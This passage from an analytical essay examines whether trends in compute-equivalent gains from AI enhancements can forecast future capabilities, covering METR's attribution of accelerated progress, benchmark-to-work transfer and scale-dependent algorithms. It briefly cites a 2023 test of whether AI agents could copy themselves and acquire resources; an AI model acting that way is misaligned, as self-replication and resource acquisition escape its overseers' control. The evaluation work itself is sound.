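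METR's attribution also requires AI to have helped researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress in capability comes partly from more training compute, which grows at a rate c, and partly from better methods, which add a rate a. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total means that a has to rise to a′, where

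c + a′ = 2(c + a), so a′ / a = 2 + c / a

If compute and methods contribute equally to progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast. If compute contributes a third, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and the compute grows no faster than before, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to work 4 to 9 times as fast. After several months at the higher pace, they would have used up the easier ideas, so Cotra estimates that they would now need to work about 10 times as fast.

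That is close to the average 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. It is far above the 1.4- to 2-fold gain that technical workers reported in METR's survey, though many of them did not have Anthropic's newest internal models. Nostalgebraist's account does not require such a leap in productivity. Cotra's estimate would be lower if compute for experiments matters less than she assumes, but AI assistance would still have to be remarkably effective.

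The two explanations may be right about different months. METR gives non-AI factors a large role in late 2025, when nostalgebraist places the effect of reinforcement learning. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why progress was still fast a year later. METR had access to internal evidence on that question, so its view deserves some weight. But 80% is a subjective estimate, and the team was not unanimous even about the doubling.

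### Extending the line under each explanation

If nostalgebraist is right, there has been one major invention since the trend's data ended, and it appears in the record twice because companies adopted it at different times. A forecaster who counted the two breaks as separate discoveries would overestimate how often discoveries happen. There would also be little reason to expect the same cause to produce a third acceleration at either company. The pace could fall, because part of it may come from giving reinforcement learning a growing share of training compute, and dprkay suspects that this share is already too high to double again.

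If METR is right, progress now speeds up as models improve, so a straight line through past scores will probably underestimate future ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone, which is 80% of a doubling if causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They had recently put the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 at under 4%, even on their most aggressive assumptions. They and Cotra expect the effect to grow as better models do more of the research. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

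According to dprkay, METR's fitted line now rises by 29 AECI points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year, a difference of about 14 points each year.

| Pace from October 2026 | Points gained in two years |
|---|---|
| Returns at once to the earlier pace | 31 |
| Stays at the current pace | 58 |
| Stays the same for a year, then doubles | 87 |

All of these figures are for Anthropic's newest models. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, a model whose weights became public in 2024 could probably get a large one-time gain from reasoning training, provided people can afford the training or have a teacher model to copy. If METR's explanation is right, AI researchers might keep finding new ways to improve old models, but only if somebody assigns them to that work instead of to the next model.

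OpenAI's later models can help distinguish the explanations. If AI is doing much of the research at both companies, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time, but there is no reason to expect this if reasoning training simply arrived late at Anthropic. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year from September 2024 to August 2025, then by about 16 or 17 a year until April 2026. This is not a clear second speedup, but METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI only for October 2026, six months after these scores end.

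## Whether gains on benchmarks carry over to other kinds of work

The fourth premise is that gains on benchmarks carry over to other kinds of work. The benchmarks behind the trend consist mostly of school mathematics, short programs and factual questions, but a risk assessor may want to know how well a model can plan a laboratory experiment or break into a company's network. If the gains don't carry over, a forecaster could be right about the pace of invention and still be wrong about those tasks.

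### How much one method's gain varies

Gains from a single method vary widely even between benchmarks. Toolformer, the small model fine-tuned to use tools, outscored GPT-3 on factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Since GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, Davidson and colleagues put the gain on these tasks as equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. They found no significant improvement on translation, even though one of the tools was a translation system. Their estimates for other methods vary just as much.

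| Method | Larger gains | Smaller gains |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Over 7 on question answering, none on translation |
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 on following instructions | Over 130 on two summarising tests and a test of truthfulness, little or none on many language benchmarks |
| RETRO, which looks up similar text while predicting the next word | 43 on Wikipedia articles | 8 to 17 on web pages, almost none on two other collections of text |
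| Prompting with solved examples | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a mixed set of language tasks | About 2 on two question-answering tests |
| Chain of thought | Over 67 on joining letters taken from words | About 9 on questions about sport, less on other common-sense tests |

Some of this variation comes from the unit, since an enhancement gets a very large multiple wherever scaling helps little. The unit can't explain the zeros, because a method that doesn't raise the score at all has no gain in any unit.

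People can often explain a large or small gain afterwards. Lifland and colleagues note that RETRO gained most on text that closely resembled its training data, and that HotpotQA, where LATS did so well, may suit scaffolding because each question requires several facts. Predicting a gain is harder. Toolformer did not get better at translation, although its list of tools would have led people to expect it.

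Reasoning training, which brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics, helped with a wider range of tasks than many earlier methods. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark in its collection with scores for both. The reasoning models showed essentially no gain on about 10% of the benchmarks and gained more than 5 percentage points on most of the others.

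Reasoning models scored far above the trend for other models on Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition. They barely improved on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview, an early version of o1, was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing.

Gains also varied among the tasks that benefited. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large reasoning budget had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Mock AIME and MATH both consist of competition mathematics, but OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH. The gain therefore depends on the combination of model and task.

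The 10% figure does not imply that reasoning training helps with 90% of work. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, and these are the tasks on which reasoning models do best. A collection with more open-ended work would probably have had more zeros.

### Whether ease of checking explains the pattern

Reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever led to a good answer only if there is a way to recognise one. A program can mark an AIME answer instantly because it is always a whole number from 0 to 999, but no program can mark a short story as reliably. Epoch AI suggests that this partly explains the difference between Mock AIME and the writing test, along with the large effort AI companies have put into mathematics.

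Reasoning training doesn't always help most on tasks whose answers are easy to check. AidanBench tests creative answers to open-ended questions, yet o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, was known for good writing and had probably used more training compute. On GeoBench, a program can easily measure the distance between a guess and the true location, but models still do poorly. Epoch AI suspects that this is because they are weak at interpreting images. But reasoning models did improve on VPCT, a test of physical reasoning that also uses images.

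Chain-of-thought prompting is a further reason for doubt. *To CoT or not to CoT?* found that its benefits also came mainly in mathematics and logic, even though prompting involves no training and so doesn't require anyone to check answers. Part of the pattern must therefore come from the tasks themselves. Writing out steps can help a model solve an algebra problem but may be of little use for recognising a street in a photograph.

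Another possible explanation, from Lifland and colleagues, is that enhancements help most with abilities that language models lack, such as long-range planning, and less with those they already have, such as translation. This would fit Toolformer's results. Several of these explanations may be partly right. Epoch AI thinks that ease of checking and the use of images probably both matter, but that it is still hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given benchmark, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

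If ease of checking is a large part of the explanation, gains should spread as developers learn to train models on tasks that are hard to check. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's work on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for which the company developed general techniques for such tasks. Olympiad competitors write full proofs, which people mark by hand. But a proof is hard to check mainly because it takes an expert's time, and experts nearly always end up agreeing on whether it is correct. They often disagree about whether a research plan is promising, and it may take months to find out.

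In November 2026, METR added tasks that require more judgement to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some other abilities continued to improve exponentially.

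These results are good evidence that models are still weak at judgement, but they don't show how much enhancements have helped. A model could get much better at designing evaluations before METR's staff found one of its designs useful, and a test that only counts useful designs would miss that progress.

### What a forecaster would need to know

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, two computer scientists who study causal inference, worked out when researchers can apply a result from one setting to another. They call this transportability. In one of their examples, an experiment in Los Angeles has measured the effect of a treatment, and somebody wants to know its effect in New York, where the mix of ages is different. If age is the only difference between the cities that changes the effect, the solution is to take the effect at each age from Los Angeles and weight it by the ages of New Yorkers:

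P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all ages z

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and the asterisk marks New York. The "do" means that researchers give people the treatment instead of observing who takes it. The calculation works only if researchers know which factors change the effect, have measured them in both cities, and included people of every relevant age in the original experiment. If everyone in the Los Angeles experiment was under 60, weighting the results cannot recover the effect on 80-year-old New Yorkers.

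For an enhancement, z could be the type of task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a gain of 100 on mathematics problems, 10 on programming and 1 (no gain) on writing. The gains are multiples, so it makes sense to average their logarithms, which gives the geometric mean. With equal weights, the average is 10. But suppose the job in question is 10% mathematics, 30% programming and 60% writing. The calculation is then

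log₁₀(gain) = 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5

which makes the average gain about 3.2. The method and the measurements are the same in both cases, and only the mix of tasks has changed.

If nobody had measured the gain on writing, the forecaster would have to guess it. Guesses from 1 to 100 would give averages from 3.2 to 50. More data on mathematics and programming would not narrow that range.

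Forecasters have little of the information this calculation requires. They disagree about what changes the gain, and they rarely know the mix of tasks in the job they care about. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) is a rare attempt to measure such a mix. OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents into phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Much of the output was for writing code and monitoring training runs, and very little was for high-level planning. But this is the mix of tasks that researchers gave to agents, and people tend to give agents the tasks that agents do well, so weighting gains by this mix would probably overstate the gain for OpenAI's research as a whole.

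### The "average task" behind the trend

Lifland and colleagues knew that gains varied across tasks and tried to adjust each one to an "average task", meaning the average of the tasks that matter for forecasting risk. They sorted benchmarks into groups and chose the five they considered most relevant: question answering, common-sense reasoning, mathematics, coding, and benchmarks that combine many tasks. Their rule, which they called very naive, was to count a fifth of a method's gain for each of the five groups it helped with. They estimated that WebGPT had a gain of 20 on question answering and was somewhat useful elsewhere, so they multiplied 20 by 2/5 and got 8.

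The rule assigns a gain of 0 to tasks the method doesn't help, but gains are multiples, so it should assign 1. With a gain of 20 on two groups and 1 on the other three, the ordinary average would be 8.6. The larger problem is that the rule averages the multiples instead of their logarithms. Averaging the logarithms gives a gain of 20^(2/5), or about 3.3.

The rule fails for small gains. For a coding method with a gain of 3, it would give an average gain of 3 × 1/5, or 0.6, which would mean the method made the model worse. The logarithmic version gives about 1.2.

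Correcting the figure for WebGPT alone would hardly change the trend. It would lower the total CEG for October 2023 by only about 6%, because tools are the lowest-ranked category in the formula. Lifland and colleagues' inconsistent use of the rule matters more. Choosing solutions with a verifier had a measured gain of more than 26 on school mathematics. Counting a fifth of that would give about 5, and the logarithmic version of the rule would give 1.9, but they used 20. A figure that high may be justified if verification also helps with other tasks, but the experiment didn't test that.

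Their estimate for prompting with solved examples was also generous. They used the gain of 26 from SuperGLUE, although they had recorded gains of over 200 on two other tasks and only 1 to 2 on six. The geometric mean of all nine gains is about 6, using 200 for each of the two largest and 1.5 for each of the six smallest.

Using 6 instead of 26 would make the trend steeper. Prompting with solved examples is the only method in the data in May 2020, so the total at that date would be about four times lower. By October 2023 the data include many other methods, and the total would be only about 1.3 times lower. So accounting properly for differences between tasks would not necessarily lower the forecast.

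Lifland and colleagues recommended that anyone interested in a specific domain do as much analysis as possible on benchmarks from that domain.

### From benchmarks to work inside AI companies

Even a benchmark from the right domain may be a poor guide to performance on real work. The best-known attempt to relate the two is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. When METR introduced the measure, it acknowledged that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was still unclear.

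In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the horizons that METR's method would give, and compared them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had measured on its own researchers' work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

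The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer comparison because they match the models. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation beyond the range METR trusted at the time. Before the November update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

Naam's OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up to the September report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives some of the follow-up's other results. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Performance therefore varies as much between kinds of work within one company as between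 many benchmarks. Ease of checking doesn't obviously explain the difference, since programmers can test inference code by running it.

The September report is more favourable to the agents. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths. But a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

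Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but is not significantly accelerating it from end to end. This fits Naam's general picture, but it is a finding about the speed of research and does not confirm a horizon of 9 minutes.

The horizon of 12 minutes reflects how reliably an agent works alone, while the description of an intern that can do some tasks lasting days is about what it can do with supervision, so the two don't necessarily conflict. The comparison with METR's benchmark also mixes two measures of difficulty, since METR times people as they work on its tasks and OpenAI estimates how long a person would have taken. If an employee who knows the company's code would be faster than METR's testers, the same task would count as shorter at OpenAI.

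An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. One objection that Naam discusses is that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible. An agent may lack access to a file, for example, or the experiment it is asked to fix may rest on a bad idea. Suppose that an agent's chance of success on a possible task of t hours is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + t/8)

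so that it succeeds half the time on tasks of eight hours. Mixing in some impossible tasks has the following effect.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 18% | 5.1 hours | 12 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 hours | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's results follow a similar pattern. If agents succeed at 80% of tasks that take about 12 minutes and 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, then making tasks ten to twenty times as long lowers the success rate by only 34 points. Something other than length must cause many of the failures. Some tasks may be impossible, or agents may make careless mistakes on short tasks. An employer would find the agent unreliable in either case, but only careless mistakes would be evidence that the benchmark had overestimated its ability.

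The fourth premise depends less on the size of the gap than on whether the gap is changing. If horizons at work were always a thirtieth of those on benchmarks, a tenfold improvement on benchmarks would still mean a tenfold improvement at work. The most direct evidence against the premise is that OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from benchmarks would predict. Naam argues from this that the gap is growing.

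It covers only a few months at one company, though, and the tasks were changing. OpenAI says its researchers are giving agents longer and higher-level work. In the invented example, raising the share of impossible tasks from 15% to 18% would cancel out a 2.5-fold improvement in the agent. The company's measurements may also be biased in the opposite direction. An AI classifier judged whether tasks in the September report had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes, so these data are probably also missing work that is hard to check.

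The comparison is hard to extend to Anthropic. Naam used little or no data from the company because it had published less than OpenAI. METR estimates that the pace of progress there has roughly doubled, but only on well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from this estimate would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, less than a year away. This assumes that gains on well-specified tasks carry over to the rest of research. Because METR's estimate covers only those tasks, it is compatible with the gap Naam describes.

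All these workplace figures reflect changes of model as well as enhancements, so they are evidence about whether AI progress in general carries over to work. Nobody seems to have measured the gain from a single enhancement to a fixed model on both a benchmark and a company's ordinary work.

### Dangerous capabilities

Data on dangerous tasks are even scarcer. Davidson and colleagues had no estimate of compute-equivalent gain for any dangerous task. They describe a 2023 test of whether AI agents could copy themselves and acquire resources. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as searching files for a password, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. The results of this test and of the chemistry experiments that GPT-4 ran with scaffolding cannot be converted into training compute. One of Lifland and colleagues' priorities for future work was to study benchmarks for dangerous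 capabilities directly.

Developers have also put less effort into improving models at these tasks than at mathematics or ordinary programming, so any gain is probably mostly a side effect of training for something else. This makes past gains an uncertain guide to what an outsider could achieve with a published model. The side effect could be small, since skills learned from competition mathematics may do little for planning a laboratory experiment. But someone who fine-tuned the model specifically for laboratory work might get a much larger gain than any developer has reported, because nobody has yet made the easy improvements.

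An average over tasks is the wrong summary for judging risk. A single narrow ability can be dangerous even if the average gain is small, while a large gain on some steps of a harmful project may not be enough to complete it. Suppose a project has three steps and a model has a 50% chance of completing each. If an enhancement raises that chance to 90% for two of the steps, the chance of completing the whole project rises from about 13% to about 41%. It would be 73% if the enhancement helped equally with all three steps, and 81% if it helped with only two but a skilled person could reliably do the third. The same enhancement can therefore pose quite different risks depending on who uses it.

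Some dangerous tasks are closer to the existing data than others. Hacking, for example, has a lot in common with ordinary programming, and a program can often check whether an attack has worked. A forecaster can therefore use gains in programming as a rough guide to gains in hacking. Consistent with this, OpenAI found preliminary evidence in August 2026 that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under its safety framework, and it moved work on the model to more secure systems.

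Laboratory biology is much less like the tasks in the data. Experiments are slow and expensive, success depends partly on manual skill, and a written plan may convince an examiner and still fail. A forecaster could use gains on biology questions to predict gains in the factual knowledge the work requires. There is little evidence for predicting gains in the practical part, so the range of plausible gains has to include both no gain and a gain larger than any in the existing data.

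## How gains change with the size of the model and the compute spent

The fifth premise is that past gains will hold for the model and amount of compute being forecast. Extrapolating the trend assumes this, since it treats each method's gain as the same for models of every size. Pre-training experiments suggest that this is about right for most methods but badly wrong for a few.

### Compute saved and compute matched

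*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team led by Hans Gundlach at MIT, measures a gain by how much compute a new method saves, and treats that gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C / f(C).

The compute-equivalent gain of Davidson and colleagues goes in the other direction, from the improved model's compute C to the larger amount that the old method would need. If that multiple is g(C), then

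g(C) = f(C × g(C))

Because g is f at a larger amount of compute, the two are equal if the gain is constant, and g is larger if the gain grows with scale.

The MIT team's results show how far apart they can be. The team compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older network design, by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Some loss is unavoidable because text isn't fully predictable. For the rest, the team fitted these curves:

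- LSTM: loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

On these curves, a Transformer needs about a fifteenth of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^17 operations, so f is about 15. But an LSTM would need about 40 times the compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^17 operations, so g is about 40. Each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies f by about 1.9 and g by about 2.4.

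A developer who wants to match last year's performance for less money needs f, the compute saved. Someone who wants to know how much an enhancement will improve an existing model needs g. They will underestimate a scale-dependent gain if they use a published figure for compute saved instead.

### Two large changes and many small ones

The MIT team set out to explain an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that the compute needed to pre-train a language model to a given level fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When the team tested single components on a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, the largest gain was a factor of 1.87, from a change in how the network keeps its internal signals in a workable range. A newer optimiser gave a gain of 1.67 and a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. The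 combined gain was less than a factor of 10, and smaller than the product of the separate gains.

The team then trained models of several sizes. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching a loss 3.4 above the unavoidable part. At a harder target of 2.5 above it, which takes more compute, they were 29 times as efficient. Extending the curves to 2017 levels of compute, when the Transformer appeared, gives a ratio of about 77. Reversing four later improvements to the Transformer hardly changed the slope of its curve, so their combined gain seems to be nearly the same at every scale.

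A second change, in how developers were advised to divide extra compute between model size and data, also mattered more at larger scales. An influential rule from 2020 put most of it into larger models, while a rule from 2022 split it evenly, correcting the kind of imbalance that inflated the measured gain from chain of thought. The team used published formulas to calculate the benefit of the newer rule, then combined all its estimates for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023.

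| Change since 2012 | Gain in 2023 | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. For a training run of 10^16 operations, all the changes together may give about a 20-fold gain, or 1.3 times a year, compared with 2.1 times a year for the larger run. Computer chips improved more than 20-fold over the same period, so developers with small budgets may have gained more from hardware than from algorithms.

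The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the small-scale results. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the team extended the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% wider or narrower, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 operations. The two large changes would still account for most of the total. But more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs, and the calculation assumes that developers followed the two published rules. The experiments also cover only pre-training, and only on one collection of text.

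*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) looked for the same pattern in a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. With model size and data fixed, progress was equivalent to a gain of about 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026. The gains were similar for models with 124 million and 350 million parameters, and if anything slightly larger for the smaller models. None of the tricks clearly depended on scale, but the competition's founder expects some of them to fail on larger models. A forecaster could probably ignore scale for a method picked at random from this record, but ignoring it for a method like the Transformer would lead to a large error.

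### The same models, growing by 63% a year or not at all

When a method's advantage grows with scale, that growth can be mistaken for a series of new inventions. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change nothing but the amount of compute until 2025. If the extra compute makes the Transformer's advantage ten times larger, the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress would show a further tenfold improvement over those years, or nearly 40% a year.

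*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a similar example using its own curves. It takes a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. In these models, only part of the network works on each piece of text. The same models show an efficiency gain that grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

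The constant gain of 2 may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers on the gain from mixture of experts. One estimates it at 7 for 10^22 operations and the other at 20 for 10^20, and in both the gain rises with compute. If so, the lower growth rate is probably above zero, but it still depends on the choice of reference.

Total CEG is also measured relative to a reference, the unenhanced model. If enhancements help larger models more, the total can rise because researchers have started to test them on larger models, even in a year without a new method. The owner of an existing model gets none of that growth, since the model's pre-training compute is fixed.

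### Whether post-training gains grow with scale

Chain of thought provides the clearest evidence that at least one post-training gain depends on scale. The table compares the scores that Wei and colleagues and Lewkowycz and colleagues reported for the PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column compares the odds of a correct answer, which partly adjusts for scores moving less near 0% and 100%.

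| PaLM model | Ordinary prompt | Chain of thought | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.8 |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | 4 |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.5% | 6 |

Measured in training compute, the gain was below 1 for the smallest model and at least 9 for the middle one. It can't be calculated for the largest because there is no larger PaLM to compare it with. Most of the change in the odds came between the smallest and middle models, which looks more like a threshold than steady growth.

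The threshold needn't be a particular number of parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model that Boizard and colleagues fine-tuned on a larger model's reasoning answers did very well at mathematics, although it was smaller than the PaLM model that chain of thought failed to help. It was also much newer, and it learned from fine-tuning instead of a few examples in a prompt. A model's current abilities are probably a better basis for a forecast than its size.

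Reinforcement learning plausibly has a threshold of its own, because it can strengthen only successes that the model produces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 16 attempts at each problem. If it has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, it will succeed at least once on 81% of the problems. If the chance is 0.1%, it will do so on only 1.6% of them and will have almost nothing to learn from. A larger base model that starts with more successes would then gain more from the same training. Copying a teacher's answers avoids this problem, because the student doesn't need to find them itself.

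Forethought reports that small models also tend to stop improving under reinforcement learning at a lower level than larger ones. It says the gains probably grow strongly with scale, but that the evidence is only suggestive. Nobody has published a function relating compute to gain for reinforcement learning like the one for Transformers. A clean experiment would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes late in training, and any earlier choice of data or method could affect the result. Reinforcement learning may also help most on unfamiliar kinds of task, and there is no agreed way to measure that benefit.

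Researchers can also scale up the reinforcement learning itself. Epoch AI cites work by Khatri and colleagues in which better algorithms changed how steeply performance rose with reinforcement-learning compute. An outsider with enough money can increase this compute for a published model, even though its pre-training is finished.

If chain of thought is typical, the trend will overestimate gains for models less capable than those in the experiments and may underestimate them for more capable ones. The overestimate would be serious for a small open-weight model of the PaLM era. It is probably less serious for current models because most are well past the point where chain of thought began to work, though a future method may have a higher threshold.

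### Measuring progress more often

Scale-dependence causes less trouble if researchers measure progress often, as Tom Davidson argues about AI companies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Davidson, who also led the 2023 survey of enhancements, asks whether AI systems that improve their own software could cause runaway progress without more computing power. Past progress would be a poor guide to that if much of it came from training runs getting larger.

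He illustrates the bias with made-up figures. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the gain is

10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3

In this comparison, the new algorithms benefit from the larger training run. To remove that benefit, the company would train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain with compute held fixed is a factor of 2.5.

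The bias is small here because compute only tripled between measurements. In another of his invented examples, a company discovers mixture of experts and then increases its training compute a thousandfold before measuring the gain. It finds a gain of 4, although the gain at the original scale was only about 1.1.

Davidson concludes that scale-dependence is probably not a major obstacle to runaway progress. That conclusion depends on a guess that companies compare each new model with recent algorithms, and no company has published the figures needed to check it. Even a small bias grows when a forecaster extends the trend. Over three years, gains of 3 times a year compound to 27 times, while gains of 2.5 times a year compound to about 16 times. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish efficiency estimates at several scales, which would help show how large the correction should be.

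His correction is easier to apply to enhancements than to pre-training. Researchers could keep one model and test each year's new methods on it, as Lifland and colleagues proposed, without paying for another large training run. The published record is closer to a series of frequent measurements on ever larger models, which would not be enough for a forecast about an old model.

### How fast AI software improves overall

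Forecasters who want a broader figure can turn to estimates of all software progress, meaning the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and related it to compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). With the average values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, this factor is about 6. But the estimates of k differ across the three families of Llama models used. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20.

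This uses the same line through the scores as the CEG estimates and is equally sensitive to its slope. It also assumes that better software raises b but doesn't change k, so the gain is the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues point out that k might change too, but they lacked the data to test this.

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed estimates of software progress for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess is that progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Over two years, that interval runs from fourfold to 2,500-fold. Ho's guess allows for post-training, but none of the published estimates fully captures it because companies reveal too little about the compute they use for it. The only yearly figure for post-training that Ho lists is an informal estimate of threefold from Anthropic's safety policy, which gives no reasoning for it.

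Ho's central figure equals the tentative enhancement trend of one order of magnitude a year, but it doesn't confirm that trend, because estimates of software progress include better network designs and pre-training data, which can't be added to a model after its training, and mostly leave out the scaffolding and tools that the enhancement trend includes. The lack of good data on software progress also limits other forecasts. In the model in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether runaway progress occurs, more than any other factor.

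### Better data as a rival explanation

Much of the measured progress may come from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the newer Qwen3, whose training data included large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge expects Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but nobody tests models on such questions.

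Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better training recipes. They took a published recipe and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. The joint improvement was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains gives 44, so here too they overstate the joint gain.

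Larger models may benefit less from improvements in training data. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost any text. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering data helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. If so, part of the gain from data shrinks with scale, while the gain from the Transformer grows.

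Gundlach doubts that most progress comes from data. A modern replication of the smallest GPT-2 needed about a tenth as much training text as the original, but OpenAI had trained the original on the same text many times. Much of the saving may therefore have come from avoiding repetition and choosing a better amount of data. Gundlach estimates the gain from data quality alone at perhaps 2 to 4 times, though he finds the case for data more convincing on specialised benchmarks. Byrnes guesses roughly how the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 over seven years breaks down, choosing figures that fit the total: 6 times from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data.

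Scale-dependence and better data probably both contributed. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependence does. Anyone with a published model can still use some of that data for fine-tuning, as Minerva's developers did with scientific papers. How much the model gains will then depend on whether somebody has prepared good data for the task.

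## Whether one model's gains run out

The fifth premise also requires enhancements to keep improving one fixed model at the historical rate, and at some point they presumably can't. As an extreme case, Lifland and colleagues think it would be practically impossible to find enhancements that made GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to train, so if they are right, GPT-2's gain on that task has to stay below four orders of magnitude. If the gain grew by one order of magnitude a year, it would reach that limit in four years.

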